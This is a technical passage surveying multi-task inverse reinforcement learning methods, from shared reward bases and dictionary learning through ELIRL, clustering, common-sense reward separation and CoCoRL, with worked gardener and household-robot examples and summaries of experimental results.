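Suppose a robot gathers plants in gardens, and four base features record whether a cell contains strawberries, nettles, raspberries or thistles. Earlier gardeners treated the two berries alike and the two prickly plants alike, so the columns of L are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Every reward in this basis has the form

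w = s₁(1, 0, 1, 0) + s₂(0, 1, 0, 1) = (s₁, s₂, s₁, s₂).

A new gardener has the reward (2, −1, 2, −1). With the basis, the robot needs only s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1 to recover this reward, instead of evidence about all four plants. Demonstrations in a garden with only strawberries and nettles can provide both values. The basis then gives 2 for raspberries and −1 for thistles, so the robot can also work in a garden that has them.

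Another gardener likes strawberries and dislikes raspberries just as strongly, which gives the reward (1, 0, −1, 0). Its dot product with each column of L is 0, so the closest reward the basis can express is (0, 0, 0, 0), under which every policy is optimal. More demonstrations don't help, because no choice of s₁ and s₂ gives the two berries opposite signs.

The outcome can be worse if the demonstrations come from a garden without raspberries. The coefficients (1, 0) then fit this gardener perfectly, and in the next garden the robot picks raspberries, which the gardener dislikes. The basis fills gaps in the demonstrations the same way whether or not the new gardener resembles the earlier ones.

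### How errors turn into features

The basis in this example is exactly right, but an algorithm has to build it from inferred rewards, which are often partly arbitrary. Suppose the three earlier gardeners had the true rewards (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), and the third gardener's garden had no raspberries. Any weight on raspberries then fits the third gardener's demonstrations equally well. The table shows the result if the algorithm infers the other weights correctly and chooses the two basis vectors that reconstruct all three rewards with the smallest squared error. The last column gives the closest reward in that basis to (1, 0, 1, 0), the reward of someone who only likes berries.

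| Raspberry weight inferred for the third gardener | Third inferred reward | Berry lover's reward in the resulting basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true value) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| 0 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (1.10, −0.03, 0.88, −0.03) |
| −5 | (1, 1, −5, 1) | (0.08, 0.24, 0.95, 0.24) |

In the last row, the error is so large that one basis vector represents little besides raspberries. The other vector, which points along (1, 2, 1, 2), combines the two real features. A robot with the resulting reward would rather pick nettles than strawberries, although the algorithm inferred the first two gardeners' rewards perfectly. Inference methods that pull undetermined weights towards 0 reduce this problem, as the middle row shows, but don't eliminate it.

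Rescaling and shaping cause similar problems. If one inferred reward comes out ten times too large, its squared errors count a hundred times as much. Shaping terms that differ from task to task look like differences in preference, so some columns of the basis may represent them even though they have no effect on behaviour. With many tasks, unrelated errors point in different directions and the shared features are easier to identify, but more tasks don't help with a feature that is missing from all of them, such as raspberries when no garden has any.

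### A dictionary of primitive rewards

In *Feature learning for multi-task inverse reinforcement learning*, Mangin and Oudeyer (2014) fit L and the coefficients together, directly to the demonstrations, instead of factorising rewards that have already been inferred. They call L a *dictionary* and its columns primitive tasks. Their motivating example is a child who watches a new ball game and already knows how to run, grasp and throw, so only the combination is new.

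For each single task, they use an inference rule that Neu and Szepesvári published in 2007, which looks for a reward whose policy matches the demonstrator's choices. Let Q(x, a) be the optimal action value of a in state x. The modelled agent chooses a with probability π(a|x) proportional to exp(βQ(x, a)), so better actions are more likely, and β sets how much more. The cost of a reward wᵢ is

Jᵢ(wᵢ) = Σ μ̂ᵢ(x) (π(a|x) − π̂ᵢ(a|x))²,

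summed over states and actions. Here π̂ᵢ(a|x) is the share of visits to x on which the demonstrator chose a, and μ̂ᵢ(x) is the share of time the demonstrator spent in x. A procedure much like ordinary planning gives the gradient of Q, and from it the gradient of the cost, gᵢ.

With several tasks, the algorithm minimises the sum of the costs by alternating between two kinds of step, where α is the step size:

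- With the coefficients fixed, L ← L − α Σᵢ gᵢsᵢᵀ.
- With the dictionary fixed, sᵢ ← sᵢ − α Lᵀgᵢ, separately for each task.

The first update changes each primitive reward mainly in response to the tasks that use it most. Shaping can't distort either update, because it lowers Q by the same amount for every action in a state and so leaves the modelled choices and the loss unchanged.

Mangin and Oudeyer tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid where moves succeed 70% of the time and otherwise go in a random direction. They supplied no base features and represented each reward as a table of 400 numbers, one for each pair of state and action. They drew five primitive rewards at random, mixed them into 100 training tasks, and gave the method 10 demonstrations of 10 steps for each task. The method did better than learning each reward separately when there were many tasks and a moderate number of demonstrations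 per task, and its performance improved as they added tasks.

To test feature transfer, they then mixed the same five primitives into 100 new tasks, kept the learned dictionary, and inferred new coefficients from a single demonstration of each task. They planned with each inferred reward and averaged the true value of the resulting policy over all starting cells. Using the shared dictionary worked better than learning each new task from scratch. The reward learned from scratch often described only the area around the demonstration, while the dictionary could also give good estimates of value in parts of the grid that the demonstrator never entered.

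Two simpler dictionaries did worse. One was 15 rewards picked at random from those inferred separately for the training tasks. For the other, the researchers applied *principal component analysis*, a standard method for finding the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the separately inferred rewards and kept the first five components. This is step 2 of the loop without the later correction. They suggest that principal component analysis failed because it measures distance between tables of numbers, and tables that are far apart can describe the same behaviour. The same components were still a good starting point for their own method, which is sensitive to that choice.

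This is direct evidence that learned features can help on unseen tasks, but the conditions were favourable. Every new task was an exact mixture of the five primitives, the grid never changed, and the algorithm was given the transition probabilities. No test task resembled the example of the gardener who likes one berry and dislikes the other.

### Adding tasks one at a time

The dictionary method needs all the training tasks at once. A household robot might learn to load the dishwasher one month and to set the table the next, and it would be slow to start again from the first demonstration each time. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method for tasks that arrive in sequence, Efficient Lifelong IRL (ELIRL). It uses MaxEnt as its inference rule and handles each new task t in four steps:

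1. Fit the task's reward weights on their own with MaxEnt. Call the result ŵₜ.
2. Measure how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from ŵₜ in each direction, and store this in a matrix Hₜ.
3. Keep L fixed and find the coefficients sₜ that minimise (ŵₜ − Lsₜ)ᵀHₜ(ŵₜ − Lsₜ) + η‖sₜ‖₁.
4. Keep all the coefficients fixed and change L to reduce the average of this cost over every task so far, plus a penalty on large entries in L.

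The first term minimised in step 3 approximates the MaxEnt objective near its best point with a quadratic function of the same curvature. Each update then takes little computation, because ELIRL doesn't have to return to the demonstrations or plan again for earlier tasks. The second term, weighted by η, penalises the coefficients as Ng and Russell's program penalised rewards, so small coefficients become exactly 0. This method, called *sparse coding*, favours explaining each task with only a few columns of L.

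The matrix Hₜ addresses the problem of false features. For MaxEnt, it is the covariance of the feature totals across the trajectories that the fitted model predicts, and ELIRL estimates it by sampling trajectories. If a garden has no raspberries, every trajectory has a raspberry total of 0, so the variance is 0 and an error in the raspberry weight adds no penalty. The third gardener's inferred reward of (1, 1, −5, 1) then fits the correct basis perfectly, with coefficients (1, 1).

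Take the new gardener with the reward (2, −1, 2, −1), who works among strawberries and nettles only. MaxEnt might return ŵ = (2, −1, 0, 0), with zeros for the plants that weren't there. Suppose that the totals for strawberries and nettles vary independently with variance 1, and that η = 0.2. Step 3 then minimises

(2 − s₁)² + (−1 − s₂)² + 0.2(|s₁| + |s₂|),

which gives s₁ = 1.9 and s₂ = −0.9. The reward becomes (1.9, −0.9, 1.9, −0.9), with sensible weights for both absent plants and a slight shrinkage from the penalty.

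Learning later tasks can also change earlier rewards, usually for the better. The reward for task t is Lsₜ, so it changes whenever L does, even though sₜ stays fixed after the robot has learned the task. Because these changes can also make an old reward worse, Mendez and colleagues added an optional step that repeats step 3 for an old task when the robot needs it again. This step uses only the stored ŵₜ and Hₜ and does not rerun MaxEnt, so ELIRL only approximates the re-inference in the general loop.

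#### A hundred tasks in two domains

The researchers used two simulated domains with 100 tasks each. In their version of the 32-by-32 Objectworld grid, each task assigned rewards between −10 and 5 to two, three or four of the five object colours, and each object affected the 5-by-5 block around it. The 217 base features described the distances to objects of each colour. In the highway domain, which had 71 base features, each simulated driver preferred either the left or right lane and either the second or fourth of four speeds. The algorithms received 32 demonstrations per task in Objectworld and 256 per task on the highway, each 16 steps long.

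They trained L on between 10 and 100 of the tasks, then tested every version on all 100 tasks in new random layouts. After enough training tasks, ELIRL's rewards were more accurate than single-task MaxEnt's and led to better policies. With the optional refit, it also beat GPIRL. The refit made earlier tasks benefit more from later ones and reduced the harm to the very first tasks.

| Average learning time per task | Objectworld | Highway |
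|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 16.6 s | 18.3 s |
| ELIRL | 17.1 s | 21.4 s |
| ELIRL with refit | 17.1 s | 21.4 s |
| GPIRL | 1,008 s | 392 s |

Sharing features adds little to the cost of MaxEnt, and the extra time per task doesn't grow with the number of earlier tasks.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of feature transfer. Each score is an average over all 100 tasks, so when L has seen 40 of them, the score mixes 40 familiar tasks with 60 unseen ones. Part of the improvement with more training may come from the growing share of familiar tasks. The unseen tasks also came with as many demonstrations as the rest, so the experiment doesn't measure how many demonstrations the shared features save. Mangin and Oudeyer's test with one demonstration per new task is more direct on both points, although it used a much smaller grid that never changed.

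Ideally, each column of L in Objectworld would have described the area around one colour. When Mendez and colleagues used single columns as rewards, one column responded to orange objects, but another responded to green and yellow, and a third to green, blue and yellow. Mixing colours in a column doesn't necessarily make the inferred rewards worse. In the garden, the columns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) can express exactly the same rewards as the berry and prickly-plant columns, though neither describes a natural kind of plant. Sparse coding favours simpler columns but doesn't guarantee them, so a designer can't assume that each learned feature has its own meaning.

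ELIRL can also use other inference rules that supply a fitted reward and a matrix of curvatures. For navigation in continuous space, one version replaces MaxEnt with a related method that assumes only that the demonstrations are locally optimal. Across 50 tasks, this shared version again did better than learning each task separately once it had seen enough of them. Another extension adds a matrix for each group of tasks to translate the shared basis into that group's own base features. On 40 Objectworld domains of different sizes, sharing across domains gave more accurate rewards than sharing only within each domain.

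### Finding the basis in behaviour

ELIRL infers each reward separately, then weights the errors in those rewards. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead finds the shared structure in the demonstrators' choices before computing rewards. It assumes that all the demonstrators act in the same environment and follow a maximum-entropy model, but with different rewards.

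The first stage predicts actions by estimating, for each state and action, how much more probable the action is than a fixed reference action, on a logarithmic scale. It represents these values as mixtures of k functions shared by all tasks, with k coefficients per task, and fits the functions and coefficients together to the pooled demonstrations. The second stage converts behaviour into rewards. Under the maximum-entropy model, and with one further assumption to rule out shaping, a reward is a linear function of the log-probabilities plus a constant term. The method can therefore convert the k shared functions and mix the results, which takes much less computation than solving a separate problem for each of a thousand demonstrators. This shortcut ignores a small non-linear term, but the researchers report that the omission had little or no effect on accuracy.

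The assumption about shaping is strong. In every state, a weighted average of the true reward over actions, with known weights, must equal a known value that is the same for all tasks. A reward that depends only on the state, such as 1 in a goal cell, satisfies this only if every task gives that cell the same reward. The gardeners' rewards would violate the assumption because they value the same plants differently.

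Pooling lets one demonstrator's data fill gaps in another's, but only if demonstrators who care about the relevant features visit each state. If everyone who enters one corner of a garden cares only about berries, their choices can't show how prickly plants affect behaviour there, however often they visit. To test this, Tran and colleagues deleted observations from the tasks that were most informative about one shared direction in certain states. Error in that direction grew more than when they deleted the same number of observations without targeting.

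They also measured the correlation between inferred and true rewards in states that a task's own demonstrations missed but other tasks' demonstrations covered. With 128 tasks and 500 recorded decisions per task, the correlations were 0.88 in a driving simulator, 0.53 in a navigation task with four rooms, and 0.78 in a simulated recommendation service. Inferring each reward separately with the same conversion method gave correlations of 0.74, 0.39 and 0.18, respectively, and took 4 to 13 times as long.

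In the recommendation service, the researchers then made each user's favourite genre scarcer and planned with the inferred rewards. The shared method earned the highest returns, which didn't clearly fall as users moved into states missing from their own demonstrations. This tested transfer to a changed environment for users whose rewards the algorithm had already inferred. A new user would add only k coefficients, but the researchers did not test how well the shared functions work for users absent from training.

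*PsiPhi-Learning* (2021) divides rewards in the same way, into features that all agents share and weights for each agent, and also learns from demonstrations that don't include rewards. It learns both the features and their expected discounted totals from each state and action. An agent can use these totals to speed up its own reinforcement learning.

### Demonstrations without task labels

All these methods require demonstrations grouped by task. Sometimes the groups are unknown, as when a camera in a railway station records some people catching trains and others meeting friends. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014) describes an algorithm that infers the groups and their rewards together. The algorithm starts with random rewards for a fixed number of clusters and repeats two steps. First, it computes the probability that each trajectory belongs to each cluster,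 based on how well the cluster's reward explains the actions and how common the cluster is. Then it infers each cluster's reward again, weighting each trajectory by its probability of belonging to that cluster. For a new trajectory, it averages the cluster rewards, weighting each by the probability that the trajectory belongs to that cluster.

With clustering, each column of L in wᵢ = L sᵢ is a complete reward, and each training trajectory should belong to a single column. This saves effort when many people share the same goal. It saves less when they combine common preferences in different proportions, since the gardener with the reward (2, −1, 2, −1) would need a separate cluster. On 30 small Objectworld tasks, Mendez and colleagues found that ELIRL inferred more accurate rewards than this kind of clustering and took about 1 second per task, compared with 1,239 seconds for clustering.

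A designer also has to choose the number of clusters. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, combine MaxEnt with a *Dirichlet process*, a probability model that lets the number of clusters grow with the data, and add a preference for few clusters. They simulated a robot that removes blemished onions from a conveyor belt, either by inspecting onions one by one or by rolling several at once to see more of their surface. The algorithm correctly found two clusters in most runs and only one in a few. When rolling, the demonstrator put 8 of 12 blemished onions and 4 good ones in the bin, while the robot using the learned reward put in 6 blemished and 4 good ones. With the reward learned for one-by-one inspection, the robot sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly, because a feature meant to prevent this had received too low a weight.

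### Maximum-margin inference in the loop

None of these tests of shared features uses maximum-margin inference. Mangin and Oudeyer match action probabilities, ELIRL starts from MaxEnt or its locally optimal variant, and Tran and colleagues assume a maximum-entropy model. Their results therefore don't show how well features learned from maximum-margin rewards would transfer. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) extends the maximum-margin linear program to infer a separate reward for each of several experts at once. The paper uses this extension as a baseline for learning safety constraints rather than to build features for new tasks.

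Vroman's clustering experiments include Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which is closely related to maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning. A person drove a simulated car in four styles, three times each, and the clustering algorithm had to recover one style, that of a driver who avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road. Vroman tried several inference rules within the clustering algorithm and measured how much value the resulting policy lost. The loss was 0.32 with a maximum-likelihood rule and 0.44 with a maximum-entropy rule. With the projection algorithm it was 1.50, slightly worse than the 1.45 from fitting one reward to all the drivers together. This may be because the projection algorithm guarantees only a good policy, while clustering requires comparing rewards. The experiment was small, and the test driver's style was among those in the training data, so it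 provides little evidence about unseen tasks.

MMP would be an awkward replacement for MaxEnt inside ELIRL. With ordinary slack, its objective is piecewise linear apart from the regulariser, so wherever its curvature is defined, it is the same in every direction. The matrix H would then penalise an error about an absent plant as heavily as any other. The regulariser would at least set that plant's weight to 0, which gives the milder error in the middle row of the earlier table. Squared slack would add some curvature along the difference between the expert's features and the strongest rival's.

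MMP would fit more easily into Mangin and Oudeyer's updates, which need only a gradient for each task. Loss-augmented planning provides a subgradient, and the same two formulas would use it to update L and the coefficients. A useful test would then fix L, infer coefficients for new tasks from one or two demonstrations, and include some tasks whose rewards lie partly outside the basis.

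## Can the part of a reward common to all tasks be separated out?

A shared basis lets every task combine the learned features in its own proportions, but some preferences should carry the same weight in every task. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, give the example of a household robot that takes out rubbish and mops floors. Whatever its errand, it should move safely, handle delicate objects with care, save electricity and close cupboard doors. In symbols, the assumption is

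Rᵢ = R_common + R_task,i,

where Rᵢ is the full reward for task i. If an algorithm could isolate R_common, a designer could add it to the reward for a new errand, and the robot would avoid breaking things on that errand without any new demonstrations. In terms of feature transfer, R_common is a single learned feature whose weight is 1 in every task.

### One sum, many splits

Demonstrations of task i provide evidence only about the full reward Rᵢ. For any function C,

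(R_common + C) + (R_task,i − C) = Rᵢ,

so moving C from every task part into the common part changes no full reward and no expert's behaviour. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't help, and neither does adding more tasks.

Suppose experts have demonstrated three errands: emptying the bin, mopping the floor and fetching a cup. Each expert gets a reward of 3 for completing the assigned errand and −5 for breaking a vase. The designer wants the robot to water the plants, so she writes a reward of 3 for watered plants and adds the common part. Each row of the table shows a common part that fits all three experts perfectly, provided the task-specific parts make up the difference.

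| Common part | Vase broken | Bin emptied | Floor mopped | Cup fetched | Robot sent to water the plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Waters them and spares the vase |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Knocks over any vase in its way |
| Average of the three rewards | −5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Spares the vase, but also does the other three errands if they are easy enough |

An algorithm needs an assumption or extra information to choose between these rows. Even then, it can only find what the demonstrated tasks have in common. If all three experts finish at the charging dock, a reward for returning to the dock looks common to all tasks, just as the penalty for breaking a vase does.

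### Keeping the rewards close together

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward weights for most tasks lie close to the average over all tasks. They used a later variant of MaxEnt that handles random transitions by letting each action depend only on what has already happened. For each task, the algorithm looks for weights wᵢ that maximise

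log P(demonstrations of task i | wᵢ) − (λ/2)‖wᵢ − w̄‖²,

where w̄ is the average of the current weights for all tasks and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If nobody could have broken a vase during the demonstrations of one errand, the probability of those demonstrations doesn't depend on the weight for broken vases, so the penalty moves that weight to the average from the other errands. The weight for a feature that the demonstrations do involve ends up between the average and the value that best fits this errand.

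The method was tested on a 9-by-9 grid whose open cells contain dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. Reward A favours silver and gives no weight to gold, reward B does the opposite, and reward A+B favours both. All three assign the same values to dirt, grass and lava. The algorithm received 1,000 trajectories for each of two rewards and between 1 and 100 for the third. It had no information about the cells' contents, so it had to learn a separate reward for each cell.

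With two trajectories for the third reward, the method produced a near-optimal policy in all five runs, and in the best run one trajectory was enough. Learning the third reward on its own took at least 50 trajectories even in the best run, and several runs still had negative returns after 100. Pooling all the demonstrations into one task worked for A+B, since a good policy for A or B is also good for A+B, but it never produced a positive return on A or B. Of the three values of λ that Gleave and Habryka tried, the middle one was the most reliable with very few trajectories, though all three gave near-optimal policies after about 20.

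This is good evidence that related tasks can fill gaps in a complete reward. It is weaker evidence for a reusable common part, because the grid never changed and the method always inferred the third reward together with the other two. With no demonstrations of the third task, every method failed when that task was A or B. For A, for example, the other two rewards both favour gold, which is worth nothing under A.

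Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, treat the common part as a reward in its own right. They assume that a demonstrator has an inherent reward for each state and changes it as little as possible to carry out a particular task. Their algorithm fits a baseline reward r_b and all the task rewards rᵢ together by minimising

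Σᵢ [Lᵢ(rᵢ) + D(rᵢ, r_b)].

The first term measures how poorly rᵢ explains the demonstrations of task i, and the second measures how far rᵢ is from the baseline. Minimising the second term puts as much of each reward as possible into the shared part.

The baseline depends on the choice of D. If D adds up squared differences, the best baseline is the average of the task rewards, which gives each errand a reward of 1 in the household example. If D adds up absolute differences, the best baseline is the median. Emptying the bin is worth 3, 0 and 0 in the three tasks, so its median is 0, and the baseline contains only the penalty for the vase. The *Huber loss* squares small differences but grows linearly for large ones. If the switch happens at a difference of 1, the best baseline gives emptying the bin a reward of 0.5.

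Li and Burdick compared several sharing terms in a simulation where an agent crosses hilly ground to reach different goals. The penalty for crossing each patch of ground is the same in every task, and only the bonus at the goal differs. They used up to 16 tasks with up to 10 trajectories each, and measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards. Sharing made the learned rewards significantly more accurate. The Huber loss did best on average, as one would expect when tasks differ a lot in a few states and not at all elsewhere. A measure based on entropy did very badly, so adding a sharing term is not enough by itself. They did not test the baseline on a new goal, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a planner using the learned reward will behave well.

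They also applied the method to six patients with spinal cord injuries, who leaned in the directions a physician called out while a sensor recorded their centre of pressure. The correlation between the inferred reward and an ideal reward for following the instruction ranged from about −0.39 to 0.50, depending on the patient, the direction and whether the patient was receiving electrical stimulation. They interpret this variation as differences in the patients' ability to follow instructions. But nobody knew the patients' true rewards, so a low correlation could also result from the algorithm inferring the reward incorrectly.

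### A shared term in the maximum-margin program

The multi-expert version of Ng and Russell's linear program can also include a common part. Lindner, Chen and colleagues, in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, add a shared term C to the separate rewards Rᵢ of k experts:

maximise ζ₁ + ζ₂ + … + ζₖ

subject to [(Pᵢ − Pₐ)(I − γPᵢ)⁻¹(Rᵢ + C)](s) ≥ ζᵢ for every expert i, state s and action a,

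and |Rᵢ(s)| ≤ 1, |C(s)| ≤ 1 for every i and s.

Here Pᵢ contains the transition probabilities under expert i's policy. The left side of the first constraint is the gap between the expert's action and action a, now computed with the full reward Rᵢ + C. The margin ζᵢ is the smallest such gap for expert i. To handle a new task, the designer adds C to the new reward and plans with the sum.

Rᵢ and C appear in the margins only as a sum, so a wide margin helps to choose a full reward but not to split it into Rᵢ and C.

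The margins are also a problem because the constraint above covers every action, including those the expert takes. The gaps for the expert's actions average out to 0, so no ζᵢ can be positive, and a reward of 0 everywhere is an optimal solution to the program as written. Ng and Russell avoided this by leaving out the expert's own action, whose gap is always 0. That works if the expert always takes the same action in a given state, but an expert who has to respect a limit may need to choose at random.

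Lindner and colleagues also built a MaxEnt version, which updates both parts with the same gradient but different step sizes. If all the weights start at 0, the shared weights always equal the sum of the experts' separate weights multiplied by the ratio of the two step sizes. In the household example, the shared part would therefore include rewards for emptying bins and mopping floors. A third version infers every reward separately and uses the average as the common part, which assumes the task parts cancel out.

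The split is no longer ambiguous if the designer supplies each Rᵢ and the program infers only C. But Lindner and colleagues prove that even then a suitable C may not exist if the common requirement is a limit instead of a penalty. Suppose a building's rules allow a robot to use each of two lifts for at most half of its trips, so that on every errand it must choose between them with equal probability. On one errand the lifts are equally good, and on another the second lift is worth 1 more. To make equal use optimal on the second errand, the penalty for the second lift has to be 1 higher than for the first, but on the first errand that would make the robot avoid the second lift completely. The penalty needed depends on how much the robot would gain on an errand by exceeding the limit, so no single penalty works for both.

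Their own method, CoCoRL, computes each demonstrator's feature expectations without inferring rewards, and allows any policy whose feature expectations are a mixture of the demonstrators'. The demonstrators all behave safely, so if the limits apply to expected totals of the features, every such mixture is safe too. The robot then looks for the allowed policy that earns the most under the new reward. Abbeel and Ng averaged policies in the same way, but they did it to match the expert's feature expectations, while CoCoRL uses the averages to define which policies are allowed.

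Lindner and colleagues compared the methods on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times. They tested each method with new rewards for the same goals, with new goals, and with different transition probabilities. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe and approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. The IRL methods in these tests used MaxEnt, and none learned safe policies, not even the one given the demonstrators' true rewards. Lindner and colleagues tested the maximum-margin versions only on a 3-by-3 grid, where those versions earned slightly higher returns than the MaxEnt ones but broke the limits more.

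In a driving simulator, the demonstrators turned left or right at a junction, and the test reward was for going straight. CoCoRL drove safely, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high returns. In some runs the optimiser found no policy within the safe set, so the car defaulted to waiting before the junction, which is safe but earns nothing. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes but exceeded the speed limit and drove too close to other cars. They broke the rules considerably more often under the new reward, probably because the inferred penalty was the wrong size for it.

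These tasks did contain limits, which favours a method built to learn limits. CoCoRL also requires that all the demonstrations be safe and that the features measure the unsafe events. Glazer and colleagues argue that constraints are too blunt for much of what they call common sense. A robot should avoid wasting electricity, for example, but may use some when the task requires it, and a small negative reward expresses this better than a ban.

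### When the reward is a neural network

In large or continuous environments, researchers often use *adversarial IRL*, a neural-network version of Christiano's game between a classifier and a learner. The classifier is the reward network, and the algorithm alternates between updating it and updating the agent's policy. The transition probabilities can be unknown, because the agent can try actions in a simulator.

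The penalty ‖wᵢ − w̄‖² is less useful for a neural network, because a small change to one parameter can change the rewards a lot while a large change to another has little effect. Gleave and Habryka therefore looked for a good starting point instead. Their algorithm picks a task, runs a few steps of adversarial IRL from the shared starting parameters φ to reach new parameters θ, and moves φ part of the way towards θ. After many repetitions, φ should be close to a good reward for any of the tasks. Xu, Ratner and colleagues independently used a similar idea with MaxEnt in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), so that a few gradient steps turn the starting point into a reward for a new task. According to Gleave and Habryka, this MaxEnt method worked well for navigation in a grid with known transitions. Neither method produces an explicit common part,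 since what the tasks share is spread throughout the starting parameters.

Gleave and Habryka tested their version on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on the hill at either end. Reaching the goal flag gave a reward of 100, and reaching the other gave −100. When the goal was always on the same side, ordinary adversarial IRL learned near-optimal behaviour from a handful of trajectories, which left no room for sharing to improve the result. In the harder version, the goal flag was always the same colour, but the flags could swap sides between episodes. Ordinary adversarial IRL did not reliably find a good solution there, even with 100 trajectories. The shared starting point also failed, because each update to φ depends on adversarial IRL making progress on a single task.

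They attribute the failure to the variety in the expert's behavior. An expert who always drives left is easy to imitate, but this one drives left in some episodes and right in others. They suspect a problem similar to *mode collapse*, in which a network trained to generate varied examples produces only one kind. This would seriously limit a household robot, which has to act differently depending on where things are.

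The reward network also often overfitted to the policy trained alongside it. A new policy trained on the finished network failed from most random starting points, even when the original policy had performed well.

### Supplying the task's own reward

Glazer and colleagues studied this failure. They argue that the reward for a task is usually fairly easy to write, since a camera can check whether the floor is clean, but that it is difficult to specify everything else the robot's reward should cover. They therefore supply the task reward and learn only the common part. Repeated IRL, which Amin, Jiang and Singh studied in 2017, also assumes that the task reward is known.

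If the designer knows the task rewards, the common part can be separated from them and measured in the same units. Suppose each minute of an errand reduces the reward by 1, and the designer wants to infer the penalty c for carrying a ladder past the vase. If the expert takes a two-minute detour to avoid the vase, c is at least 2, but the detour sets no upper limit. If on another errand the detour would take ten minutes and the expert walks past the vase instead, c is at most 10. A single errand may provide only one of these limits, but varied errands can narrow the range from both sides.

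The method, MT-CSIRL, modifies adversarial IRL. The usual reward network f estimates the probability that a move came from the expert as

exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the agent's own probability of making that move. Glazer and colleagues replace f with f + r̄ₜ, where r̄ₜ is the known reward for task t. All the tasks share one network f, which becomes the common part, but each task has its own policy. Since f starts out random and could disrupt early learning, the algorithm multiplies it by r̄ₜ divided by the largest possible task reward when it trains these policies. The common part therefore counts for little until the agent can do the task. A new agent in the retraining test receives the plain sum r̄ₜ + f.

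The experiments use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. The researchers invented two simple common-sense rewards to compare the learned reward with the true one. One penalises the difference between the speed of the arm's gripper and a target of 0.8. The other penalises the difference between the size of each action (the sum of the absolute values of its components) and a target of 3. Neither reward depends on the task or any object in the scene.

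The common part was first learned from 60,000 trajectories of a single task, reaching past a wall to one fixed target. The agent trained during IRL acquired the expert's speed and action size. New agents trained on the finished reward all completed the task, but they did not acquire the expert's speed or action size, even when the task and target were the same. The correlation between the learned and true speed rewards was only 0.18. Two other tasks gave similar results.

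Glazer and colleagues attribute this to training the reward and the agent together, which saves computation but doesn't guarantee that the final reward can guide a new agent. They conclude that current IRL methods imitate well without learning a proper reward. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which comes from one adversarial method.

In the second experiment, they learned the reward from five experts who did the same task with different targets, such as drawers in different places. The experts supplied 10,000 trajectories each, slightly fewer in total than in the first experiment. New agents now reached 82–93% of the target speed and 90–92% of the target action size on targets absent from the training data. The improvement probably came from the variety of the data, since the amount had not grown.

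The same rewards failed on other tasks, where agents reached only 20–50% of the target speed and 43–63% of the target action size. In the last experiment, agents with no common-sense reward reached 40% and 52% of these targets on a new task, so the learned rewards seem to have added little outside their original task. Even the learned reward for a rule as simple as "move at this speed" was tied to one task, although the true reward does not depend on the task.

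Finally, they trained the reward on six tasks with five targets each, and used it to train new agents on a task not among the six. The table compares these agents with the expert, with an agent that received only the task reward, and with a multi-task version of adversarial IRL that learns the reward without splitting it.

| Agent on the unseen task | Speed (target 0.8) | Task success | Action size (target 3) | Task success |
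|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Adversarial IRL without a split | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |
| MT-CSIRL | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |

The learned common part closed about 75% of the gap between the task-only agent and the expert for speed, and about 85% for action size. It also correlated well with the true reward on the new task (0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size). The version without a split did badly even though it had demonstrations of the test task.

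The learned reward feature helped on a task it was not learned from, and it passed a demanding form of the retraining test because each new agent started from scratch. The training and test tasks were still similar. They shared one robot arm, one set of actions and one observation format, and the common-sense reward depended only on how the arm moved. A penalty for breaking things would be harder to learn, because the network would have to recognise fragile objects it had never seen. The researchers also supplied exact task rewards and thousands of trajectories per task, from experts whose rewards all contained exactly the same common part.

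### Recognising an expert on a new task

*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) also splits the reward in two and learns from several tasks, but neither part is common to all tasks. The agent has a few demonstrations of a new task, many demonstrations of related tasks, and a simulator for the new task only. For instance, a robotics laboratory might have recordings of cleaning in many homes but be unable to rebuild those homes for practice.

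The first part of the reward is a classifier d that takes a demonstration of a task and a single state and action, and estimates whether an expert on that task would have produced them. During training, state-action pairs from the same task as the demonstration are positive examples, while pairs from other tasks and from the agent's own attempts are negative. Learning carries over between tasks, but the classifier's output depends on the demonstration, so the same action can earn a high reward on one task and a low one on another.

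The second part helps an agent that has strayed from anything an expert would do. A network p estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. Training sets p to 0 at the expert's states and pushes it as high as possible elsewhere, but penalises any step from s to s′ on which p(s) exceeds p(s′) by more than the cost of one step. The shortest route back to the expert then limits the estimate. The full reward is

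d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)],

where λ is the weight of the second part, so the agent earns a bonus for moving closer to expert behaviour. Apart from a missing discount factor, the bonus is potential shaping with Φ = −λp. With a fixed p and a discount factor close to 1, it would mostly speed up learning, and the classifier would define the task.

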